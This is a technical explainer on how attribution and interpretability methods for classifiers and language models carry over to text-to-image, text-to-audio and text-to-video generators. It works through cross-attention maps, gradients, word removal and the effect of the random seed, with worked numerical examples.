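# Explaining text-to-image, text-to-audio and text-to-video models: attribution methods and how they transfer

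## What is being explained when a model turns text into an image, a sound or a video?

Text-to-image, text-to-audio and text-to-video models are neural networks that produce a picture, a recording or a clip from a short written description, called a prompt. Attribution methods trace some property of that output back to a source, such as a word in the prompt, a part of the network, or an example in the training data. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and for language models, where the output to explain is a score or a chosen word. A generator's output is a whole picture, recording or clip, and it changes whenever the random numbers used to produce it change. What an attribution method can find depends on where the prompt's words enter the computation, so we first explain how these models work. We use the prompt "a dog barks while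 rain falls" as an example for all three media.

### A picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt.

The prompt first passes through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The encoder mixes information between tokens, so in the prompt "a dog barks", the vector for "barks" also depends on "dog". A score for the word "barks" is therefore usually a score for the vector at that position, not for the word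 alone.

The model generates the image in a compressed form called the latent. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, can shrink an image to a small grid of numbers and expand the grid back into pixels. Rombach and colleagues tried shrinking each side by factors from 1 to 32. At a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 positions. The grid starts as pure noise. A U-Net, a convolutional network that scales the grid down and then up again, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the text vectors, and estimates the noise. The sampler removes part of that noise, and the process repeats. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an early attribution study of Stable Diffusion, used 30 such steps per image. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder converts the latent into pixels in one pass.

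Training works backwards from finished pictures. The developers take the latent of a captioned image, add known noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and adjust the network to make

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\|^2$$

small, where $\tau(y)$ stands for the text vectors of the caption $y$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's estimate. The error covers the whole image and the whole caption. No term in it ties the word "dog" to the region where the dog is. If such a tie exists inside the trained network, it is a by-product, and one has to establish it by experiment. Some words also leave very little to look for: in a still picture "barks" can show up as an open mouth, and "while" only as the presence of dog and rain in the same frame.

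### A sound

Kreuk, Synnaeve and colleagues (2022), in *AudioGen*, built a generator that works more like a language model. An encoder compresses the waveform, 16,000 samples per second, by a factor of 32 into audio tokens: discrete codes, each one of 2,048 possibilities and each covering 2 milliseconds. That makes 500 tokens per second, or 5,000 for a ten-second clip of our dog in the rain. A transformer produces them in order. At each place it computes a probability for every code, the sampler draws one, and the drawn code becomes part of the input for the next place. A decoder turns the finished sequence into a waveform. The text vectors come from T5, a pretrained language encoder. (Not all audio generators work this way. DiffSound, the system that Kreuk and colleagues used as their baseline, runs diffusion over codes from a mel spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and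 frequency, spaced roughly as people hear it, on the other.)

When a model generates sound in sequence, a word can affect a given moment both directly and through the sound that came before. Kreuk and colleagues have some evidence on how these influences compare. They gave a model the opening of a real recording and the caption of an unrelated one, let it continue the audio, and used an audio classifier to see whether the continuation was closer to the opening or the caption. With short openings, the text steered the result. At about 1.5 seconds of audio, the opening and the text had roughly equal influence. With longer openings the text had less influence, though its effect was still measurable at 4 seconds. So the word "rain" may matter a good deal for the first second of a clip and much less for the eighth, where the model is mostly continuing rain that is already there.

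Kreuk and colleagues note that separate "objects" are also harder to tell apart in audio, partly because sounds add together. The bark and the rain mix within the same 2 milliseconds of the recording, whereas the dog in the picture hides the rain behind it, and most positions in the picture belong mainly to one thing.

The natural-language captions used to train AudioGen had their stop words removed and their remaining words reduced to base forms, so "a dog is barking at the park" became "dog bark park". A training caption like our prompt would have become "dog bark rain fall", assuming the list of stop words included "while", as common lists do. The AudioGen paper also reports that the model doesn't capture temporal order, such as the difference between one sound following another and one sound in the background of another. An attribution method that gave "while" a large share of an AudioGen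 clip would therefore deserve some suspicion.

### A video

For video, the example is Wan, an open model that the Wan Team at Alibaba (2025), in *Wan*, described in unusual detail. It is a diffusion transformer: the denoising network consists of transformer layers instead of a U-Net. Its latent has a time axis. The autoencoder keeps the first frame separate and compresses each following group of four frames into one latent frame, while it shrinks height and width by 8. The transformer then merges blocks of 2 by 2 latent positions into single tokens, so that a clip of $1+T$ frames, each $H$ by $W$ pixels, becomes a sequence of length

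$$L=(1+T/4)\times H/16\times W/16.$$

A five-second clip at 16 frames per second has 81 frames. At 1280 by 720 pixels that gives 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 positions. The rest runs much as in the image model: noise fills the latent, the network receives it together with text vectors from a multilingual encoder, umT5, and many steps turn it into a clean latent for the decoder. (Wan predicts the direction from noise to data and not the noise itself, a variant that makes little difference here.)

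The compression limits the resolution of any explanation at this level. One latent frame covers a quarter of a second, about the length of a bark, and one token covers 16 by 16 pixels. A map over Wan's tokens might separate the dog's mouth opening from its mouth shutting, but not much more. Each layer also lets every position exchange information with every other position in every frame, so an effect of the word "barks" that enters at one frame can appear in another.

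### Seed and guidance

The seed, the number that fixes the random draws, is one of two settings that affect the output as much as the wording does. In the image and video models, it determines the starting noise and, with some samplers, a little fresh noise at each step. In AudioGen, it determines which code the sampler draws at each position.

Working with Google's image model Imagen, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) report in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that different seeds give "drastically different outputs" for the same prompt. Keeping the seed fixed does not isolate the effect of a word. When they kept the seed and changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, the structure of the new pictures was hardly related to the original's. They also found that the layout settles in the early steps, while the latent is still mostly noise.

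The question "What did the word 'dog' contribute?" therefore has at least two readings. It can refer to a single run, in which the dog stands on the left because of the noise as much as the text, or to the word's average effect over many seeds. A heat map from a single run can answer at most the first. In *Attention of a Kiss*, a study of Wan, Cole and Grierson (2025) used two seeds for each of four prompts, and they sensibly present their observations as material for intuition, not as proof.

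The other setting is guidance strength. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without its conditioning input by blanking that input at random during training. (Their input was a class label; text models do the same with the prompt, and AudioGen's developers dropped the text from 10% of training samples.) At each generation step the network then makes two estimates, and the sampler combines them:

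$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z).$$

Here $c$ is the conditioning input and $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose that at one position the estimate is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. With $w=2$, the sampler uses 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. The prompt made a difference of 0.2, and guidance added twice that difference to the 0.5 estimate. Stronger guidance makes outputs fit the prompt better but vary less, a trade-off that the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also describes.

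Papers define the scale differently. Kreuk and colleagues apply the same idea to the log-probabilities of audio tokens, and their scale of 3.0 corresponds to $w=2$ in the formula above. This matters for attribution because the size of a word's effect depends partly on the scale, which the user picks. The network also runs twice at every step, and a map taken from the prompted pass leaves out the other one. The gap between the two estimates measures the contribution of the prompt as a whole at that step, but it does not divide that contribution among the words.

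### How the words get in: cross-attention

In Stable Diffusion, AudioGen and Wan alike, text reaches the output through cross-attention, an operation in which each output position takes a weighted average of information from the prompt tokens:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

Each position supplies a query, a vector computed from its current contents, and these queries form the rows of $Q$. Each prompt token supplies a key and a value, which form the rows of $K$ and $V$. The dot product of a query and a key scores how well they match. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all tokens, so the weights at each position are positive and sum to one. The position then receives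 the weighted average of the value vectors.

In a toy example with two positions and three words, the scores at position 1 are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the first row below. The scores at position 2 are 0, 0 and 2.08, which give the second row in the same way.

| | dog | barks | rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
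| Position 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Position 1 receives 0.7 times the value vector of "dog", plus 0.2 times that of "barks" and 0.1 times that of "rain". A word's attribution map, a heat map that shows where the word is said to act, is a column of the table. The column for "dog" is (0.7, 0.1), so its map is strong at position 1 and weak at position 2. On a real latent, the column has thousands of entries, which form a picture when arranged in a grid.

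Averaging the three maps cannot show where the prompt as a whole had most influence. Each row sums to one, so the average over the three words is 1/3 at every position, for any picture and any model. Averaging down the columns instead gives 0.4 for "dog", 0.15 for "barks" and 0.45 for "rain", which at least ranks the words.

The weights are also only relative, so at any position one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Nor does a weight include the size of the value vector it multiplies. If the value vector of "dog" were close to zero, the word would add almost nothing to position 1, even with a weight of 0.7.

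A real model computes many such tables. Each transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned projections. Cole and Grierson count 30 layers with 12 heads each in the smaller version of Wan, which gives 360 maps per prompt token at every step. Their 15 steps therefore produce 5,400 maps for the word "cat" in one clip. The single heat map that a reader usually sees is a sum or an average of the maps that someone chose to include. Text may enter a model by other routes besides cross-attention. AudioGen's developers also placed the text vectors at the front of the audio sequence, where ordinary attention among the tokens can pick them up.

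Many newer generators have no separate cross-attention layers. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) put text and image tokens into one sequence and ran attention over all of it. This is joint attention, which *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats as the norm for modern image models. Text and image keep separate learned weights, but information flows both ways, and *Seg4Diff* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of exchange: image-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-image and text-to-text. An image position divides its attention among words and other image positions, so its attention weights on the words alone no longer sum to one. The text vectors also change from layer to layer, as *Rare Text Semantics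 Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out, whereas a U-Net works from a fixed set. By the later layers, the vector at "dog" may hold a good deal of information from the image.

### Which words, which parts, which examples

Attribution maps address only one of three questions people ask about a generated output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes all three. For a given output $f(x)$, researchers can score each feature of the input, each component of the model, or each training example. When the input is a prompt, prompt attribution scores how much each word contributed to the output or to part of it. Component attribution looks for the layers, attention heads or learned features responsible for some property. Training-data attribution looks for the examples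 that most influenced the result.

They argue that prompt, component and training-data attribution share techniques but differ in what they score. The simplest shared technique is to remove something and see what changes. For prompt attribution, researchers delete the word "barks" and generate again with the same seed. For component attribution, they disable or replace the output of an attention head. For training-data attribution, they would have to remove a photograph from the training set and retrain the model, which is infeasible in practice for a large generator, so they look for substitutes.

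Recent work on image models includes an example of each of the two less familiar kinds. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, mostly attention heads. The experiment generates two images from the same noise, using prompts that differ only in the phrase for one attribute, such as the main subject or the rendering style. It then repeats the first generation with the outputs of selected components copied from the second, at all 28 steps and in both the prompted and the unprompted pass. This is a form of activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see which of them change the output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the training images that most influenced a generated one. It does this by searching image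 features trained to imitate a much slower attribution method.

Shared techniques make it easy to mistake one kind of answer for another. Suppose the dog in our picture is a golden retriever, though the prompt mentions no breed. Prompt attribution may well correctly trace the whole animal to "dog". But the breed could come from a training set with many retrievers or from the particular noise of this seed, and a map over the prompt's words could not distinguish these causes. Finding the attention heads that carry "dog" would not settle it either, since heads that respond to the word could have learned to do so from many different photographs. Conversely, a list of influential training pictures does not show whether the wet fur came from "rain" or "dog".

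All three also require choosing $f(x)$. For a classifier, it is normally the score of one category. For the dog in the rain, it could be whether a dog appears, where it stands, how wet it looks or how loud the bark is, and we have no reason to expect the same words, heads or photographs to rank highest for each.

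## Why do explanation methods for classifiers and language models not carry over unchanged?

Most attribution methods for classifiers and language models take a single number, such as the score for "dog" or the probability of the next word, and divide it, or a change in it, among the parts of the input. They also rely on assumptions about the model, such as that its outputs stay comparable when a word is removed or that its attention weights form a square table. Image and audio generators violate some of these assumptions, and which ones matter depends on the method.

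### Gradients: Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a number changes when one nudges each quantity it depends on. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients to show which part of a photograph supports a classifier's decision. Their method works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that respond to different visual patterns. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map, averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map, and adds up the weighted maps:

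$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ before softmax, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. If one map has weight 0.5 and value 4 at some cell, and another has weight −0.2 and value 3, the heat map's value there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that $y^c$ can be any differentiable quantity, including one for a word in a generated caption, and not only a class score. It does have to be a single number.

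Plain gradients can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input $x'$, called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

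$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. More generally, the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

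The baseline should carry no information. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative input to which the model assigns a near-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for image classifiers and vectors of zeros for text. They also applied the method to a translation system, explaining the probability of each output token separately. The English "and" accounted for most of the probability of the German "und". Approximating the integral usually took 20 to 300 gradient computations, but translation took 100 to 1,000 because that network is highly nonlinear.

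For a text-to-image model, the blank prompt used for guidance is a reasonable candidate for the baseline, since the network was trained with it. The points between the blank prompt and the real one are more questionable because no caption produces them, but the method may still work. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the vector of zeros worked as a baseline, although it does not correspond to any valid text either.

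### Removing words: LIME and SHAP

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients. To explain a text classifier's prediction, they make many copies of the text with random words missing, run the classifier on each copy, and record the probability of the class they want to explain. They then fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which words are present, and use its coefficients as the explanation. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and allows only a limited number of words. For photographs, they gray out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. In one test, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

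SHAP divides the output by a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, assign each feature its Shapley value, a weighted average of the difference that the feature makes to every possible subset of the others:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Suppose a score is 0.1 with no words, 0.7 with "dog", 0.2 with "rain" and 0.9 with both. Adding "dog" raises the score by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. For "rain" the increases are 0.1 and 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither. With $n$ words there are $2^n$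 subsets, so Lundberg and Lee also propose an approximation, Kernel SHAP, that fits a linear model to a sample of subsets much as LIME does. It weights the samples so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

Both methods require a definition of a missing feature. Most models cannot take an input with features missing, so Lundberg and Lee replace those features with values drawn from the data and average the results. In a prompt, "dog" could be deleted, replaced with a blank token, or replaced with other words such as "cat" and "car" and the results averaged. These choices may give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that Shapley values may rely on combinations of features unlike anything in the network's training data. Deleting "dog" to leave "A barks while rain falls" probably creates such a combination for an image model. This is less of a problem for AudioGen,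 which was trained on captions without stop words.

These methods can divide the same number differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input and so determines the result. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right. The same problem would arise if a model generated a bark only when the prompt contained both "dog" and "barks".

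### Following attention: rollout, relevance propagation and AtMan

Transformers offer another route, since their attention weights already link positions to one another. But each layer mixes the tokens, so by the upper layers a position no longer stands for the word it started from. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to trace this mixing back to the input. A transformer layer adds its attention output to what was already at each position, so they average each layer's attention table $W$ with the identity matrix, $A=0.5W+0.5I$, and multiply the resulting tables through the layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation as multiplying the weights along every path from an input token to a position in a later layer, then adding up the products.

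A small case has two tokens and two layers:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The share of token 1 in position 1 after both layers is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. This is much higher than the raw second-layer attention weight of 0.2, from which the 0.6 was calculated (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6).

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. They warn that rollout rests on simplifying assumptions, and that in models that generate text from left to right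 it would favor early tokens unless corrected.

Rollout never refers to the output. For a photograph of a cat and a dog it gives the same map whether one wants to explain "cat" or "dog", as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note. Their alternative starts from a target class. It places a relevance of 1 on that class and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to what each input contributed and keeping the total constant. In each attention layer, they multiply the relevance $R$ of the attention weights by their gradient $\nabla A$, drop the negative products, average over heads, and add the identity:

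$$\bar A=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot R)^+\big].$$

They multiply these tables through the layers, as in rollout. The explanation is the row for a special token from which the classifier's prediction is computed. An image generator has neither that token nor a class to which the initial 1 can be assigned.

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) changes a model's attention scores instead of reading them. For each token, it multiplies every attention score that points at that token by 0.1, in all layers and heads, before softmax. It then measures how much the cross-entropy of a given output rises. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the model predicted "fries" with a cross-entropy of 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect, with a score of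 14.2.

In the toy attention table from the previous section, the scores at position 1 were 1.95 for "dog", 0.69 for "barks" and 0 for "rain". Multiplying the score for "dog" by 0.1 lowers its weight from 0.7 to about 0.29. At position 2 the score for "dog" was 0, so the multiplication changes nothing. A negative score would rise toward zero, which would increase the token's weight. The multiplication therefore only approximately suppresses a token, though Deiseroth and colleagues report that it worked better than masking the token completely.

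AtMan's single-token suppression also works poorly when the relevant information is spread over several tokens. A panda in a photograph covers many patches, for example, so suppressing one has little effect. Deiseroth and colleagues deal with this by suppressing similar tokens together. In a generator's prompt, the information is spread differently, because the text encoder has already mixed the words. Suppressing the vector at "dog" leaves the information from "dog" that the encoder has mixed into the vector at "barks", whereas deleting "dog" before encoding removes that information too. A study should specify which intervention it used, because the two measure different things.

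### Choosing the number

Explaining a generated picture requires choosing what to measure, and that choice can reverse the ranking of the prompt's words by importance. The figures below are invented results for removing one word at a time from "a dog barks while rain falls" and generating again, averaged over many seeds. A classifier gives the pictures from the full prompt a "dog" probability of 0.95.

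| Word removed | Fall in a classifier's "dog" probability | Mean absolute change in pixel value (0–255) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.85 | 14 |
| barks | 0.05 | 6 |
| rain | 0.02 | 41 |

"Dog" matters most and "rain" least by the classifier's probability, but "rain" matters most by pixel change. The rankings differ because the dog covers perhaps a fifth of the frame, so replacing it with pavement changes those pixels by 70 on average but the whole picture by only 14, while rain alters the light everywhere.

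Each choice has weaknesses. A classifier adds its own errors and cannot detect a property it has no category for, such as wet fur. Pixel change counts a slight shift in a dog's position as a large difference, even though most people would call it the same picture. *AudioGenX* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of attribution for AudioGen, faced the same problem with sound. It had no class labels to work from, so it compared the model's internal vectors instead.

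### The cost of a map over the output

One backward pass through an image classifier gives the gradient of a single output value, such as a class score, with respect to every input pixel. A text-to-image model takes in a handful of words and generates hundreds of thousands of pixels, and a heat map for "dog" over the generated image needs a value at every output position.

Tang and colleagues rejected gradient methods when they designed DAAM in 2022 because, they said, these methods would need a backward pass for every pixel through all the denoising steps. At 512 by 512 pixels and 30 steps, that is 262,144 × 30, or about 7.9 million passes through the network. Working on the 64 by 64 latent grid would still take 122,880 passes.

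The objection is weaker when one number describes the whole picture. A "dog" probability requires only one backward pass through the classifier, the decoder and the 30 steps. That is still expensive, because backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every step, and one must either store them all or compute them again. Integrated gradients multiply the bill further: with 50 points between the blank prompt and the real one, the method needs 50 complete generations and 1,500 backward passes through the denoising network, before counting the second pass for guidance. (Forward-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives from input to output, would in principle need one run per word for a full map, if one only wants the effect of scaling that word's vector.)

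Measuring attribution by removing words requires no gradients, and the number of runs is manageable for short prompts. Our six-word example has 64 subsets of words, so computing exact Shapley values for one seed takes 64 images, while a 20-word prompt would take over a million.

### Small edits and random seeds

Tang and colleagues rejected perturbation for another reason. In their pilot experiments, even minor changes to the input gave significantly different images. In the same paper, they also found that changing only an adjective, with the layout held fixed, changed the whole image and not just the object the adjective described.

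This finding matters because LIME and SHAP subtract one output from another. A classifier's "dog" probability means the same thing before and after an edit, but a pixel that showed the dog's ear in a generated image may show the sky after the edit, so the difference between the two values is little evidence of what the deleted word did. This is a serious obstacle to pixel-level maps made by deleting words, at least with the models of 2022. It is less serious for a score that describes the whole image, because the score remains comparable even when the layout shifts.

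The random seed makes it hard to tell whether editing a prompt caused a change in a generator's output. A classifier in normal use returns the same answer every time for the same photograph, so any change after an edit comes from the edit. A generator's output also changes with the seed, even when the prompt stays the same. Kang and colleagues measured this effect by regenerating audio clips from the same prompts with different seeds. They used an audio classifier to find the top label of each original clip, and the probability of that label fell by 0.128 on average in the new clips. Some fall is expected, because the label was picked for having the highest probability in the original clip. If we deleted a word and saw a drop of about that size in one new clip, we would have almost no evidence that the word mattered.

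To see how many runs it takes to detect a small effect, suppose that "barks" really does raise the "dog" probability by 0.05, and that the probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds. (Again, these numbers are made up.) For $n$ pairs of images, one with the word and one without, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two images of a pair. If the pairs are unrelated, it takes 128 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.025, half the size of the effect. If using the same seed for both images produced a correlation of 0.9, 13 pairs would do. But the cake experiment by Hertz and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a shared seed helps that much once the prompt has changed.

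*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's explanations are uncertain even for ordinary classifiers, partly because they depend on which altered inputs LIME randomly samples. Sampling more altered prompts at a single seed can reduce that uncertainty, but the result may still not hold for other seeds.

### Why token-based sound is closer to language

Like a language model, AudioGen assigns a probability to each token in turn, so much of the language-model setting carries over. After generating a clip, one can feed its audio tokens back into the model and compare their probabilities with attention to the word "barks" intact and suppressed. This requires no new sampling, so the random seed doesn't affect the comparison. AtMan needs token probabilities of this kind as its target, and integrated gradients has been applied to them in translation.

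At each step, a diffusion model outputs an estimate of the noise, not a probability for a choice it has made. One could add noise to a finished picture and measure how much worse the estimate gets when "dog" is removed from the prompt. Tang and colleagues describe the training error as a reweighted form of a lower bound on probability, which would give this measurement some justification. But the result depends on the amount of noise and the particular noise drawn, and a stable result requires averaging over many draws.

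Kang and colleagues adapted several older methods to AudioGen. For Grad-CAM, they tried two layers, the last cross-attention map and the vector from which the model predicts the next audio token. For AtMan, they scaled the cross-attention scores by 0.1, as in the original, and summed the changes in cross-entropy over AudioGen's parallel streams of tokens. They also used a later version of Chefer and colleagues' method, designed for models with separate encoders and decoders, but left out the influence of the text encoder, which amounts to treating each text vector as if it contained only its own word.

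Rollout averages each layer's attention table with an identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers, so it needs square tables. It could not be adapted to AudioGen, whose cross-attention table has one row per audio token and one column per text token and so isn't square. In image models with a U-Net, the number of image positions also changes from layer to layer. Joint attention uses a square table over one sequence, so rollout is possible there for a single denoising step, but its assumption that tokens mix linearly is no safer.

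Token probabilities are a less useful target for explanations when a model samples its output. In the setting that Kang and colleagues discuss, AudioGen samples from the 250 most probable codes, so the code that ends up in the clip may be only the 250th most probable. A gradient or a loss computed from the probabilities then has little to do with the code the model was most likely to produce. Cross-entropy makes this worse because it depends on the relative change in a probability. Cutting a probability from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the cross-entropy by 0.69, and so does cutting one from 0.002 to 0.001, although the second change hardly affects what the model would generate. Kang and colleagues think this partly explains why their adapted baselines did poorly.

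Feeding a finished clip back into the model also holds the earlier sound fixed, which can hide a word's effect on later sound. If "rain" determined the first second and the model mostly continued from there, the later tokens will have nearly the same probabilities with or without the word. The method would then give "rain" a low score for the eighth second, even though the clip would have had no rain without the word.

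### What each method requires

A user of a closed commercial generator can only send prompts and inspect the results, which limits them to LIME and SHAP. If the service also hides the seed, every comparison includes the full variation between seeds. In practice, the other methods need the model's weights, and they differ widely in memory use. For five-second AudioGen clips, Kang and colleagues report that AtMan takes about 7 seconds and 5 gigabytes per explanation, compared with 52 seconds and 42 gigabytes for Chefer and colleagues' method.

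| Method | Number to explain | What else it assumes | Access required | Main obstacle in a generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One differentiable score | A layer whose values correspond to input positions or words | Internal values and gradients | No built-in score; gradients must pass through every denoising step |
| Integrated gradients | One differentiable score | A neutral baseline | Gradients with respect to the input | The same cost again for each point on the path |
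| LIME | One score per altered prompt | Comparable outputs after words are removed | Outputs only | Small edits change the whole image; seed variation |
| SHAP | One score per subset of words | A definition of a missing word | Outputs only | As for LIME, plus the number of subsets |
| Attention rollout | None | One token sequence through all layers, mixed linearly | All attention weights | Cross-attention tables are not square |
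| Chefer and colleagues | A target class or token | Relevance that can be passed back layer by layer | Internal values, attention weights and gradients | No target class; high memory use |
| AtMan | The loss on a given output | A word's information sits in one token, or in similar ones | Control of attention scores, and output probabilities | No token probabilities in diffusion; sampling weakens them in audio |

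## Do cross-attention maps show which word produced which part of an image?

Cross-attention maps avoid most of the obstacles that the classifier methods run into. The model computes them anyway, so reading them takes no gradients, altered prompts or target score, and a single generation yields a map for every word. But a large weight for "dog" at some position shows only that the position drew heavily on the vector at "dog", not that the picture would have looked different there with other weights. The earliest good evidence on that point came from work on image editing.

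### Replacing the maps

Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz et al.) runs two generations from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with an edited prompt. At every step it computes the cross-attention maps for both, $M_t$ and $M_t^*$ respectively, and overwrites $M_t^*$ wholly or partly with $M_t$. The value vectors still come from the edited prompt. If "pumpkin" has replaced "lemon", a position that gives "lemon" a weight of 0.6 in the original generation applies that weight to the value vector for "pumpkin" in the edited one.

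The overwriting rule depends on the edit. For a swapped word, the method copies the original maps up to a chosen step, then uses the edited prompt's own maps. For an added phrase, it copies only the columns for words in both prompts. To strengthen or weaken a word's effect, it multiplies that word's column by a number between −2 and 2 and leaves the other columns unchanged. In the toy attention table with two positions, position 1 had weights of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "barks" and 0.1 for "rain". Doubling the "rain" column raises that last weight to 0.2, so the three weights add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

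When Hertz and colleagues copied the attention maps from the lemon cake image, "pumpkin cake" kept its layout, which using the same seed alone had not achieved, and the lemons in the background became pumpkins. Two other experiments bear more directly on attribution because they changed the column of a single word. Copying only the column for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while the rest of the picture followed a new prompt. Scaling a word's column gave gradual control over its effect, such as the amount of snow on a mountain. The maps can even override the words, since the picture still showed a bicycle when they changed "bicycle" to "car" but copied the maps through all the steps.

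So the maps causally affect the image in Imagen, the model used here. It is harder to say how much, because the evidence consists of example pictures without success rates. Hertz and colleagues also intervened only in Imagen's first stage, which produces images of 64 by 64 pixels and runs cross-attention on grids of 32 by 32 or smaller. They say this low resolution limits precise edits.

Self-attention, in which image positions take information from one another and not from the text, also helps preserve an image's layout. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by copying only the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14 from the original generation, leaving cross-attention alone. The edited images kept the original's structure. On 756 pairs of prompts about cars,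 this method scored 0.266 on a measure of whether the image changed in the same direction as the text, modestly higher than Prompt-to-Prompt's 0.245. Because a layout can be preserved without altering the cross-attention maps, the position of a dog in an image may not be determined by the word "dog".

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a word's cross-attention map contains information beyond location. They generated images from prompts such as "a red car" and "a horse standing in the park", using ten colors and ten animals, and trained a small classifier to identify the color or animal from the word's map alone. Random guessing would be 10% accurate. Average accuracy across layers was 93% to 98% for the five animals they report in detail and 76% to 93% for five colors. The same test on self-attention maps gave 36% to 59% for animals and 0% to 19% for colors.

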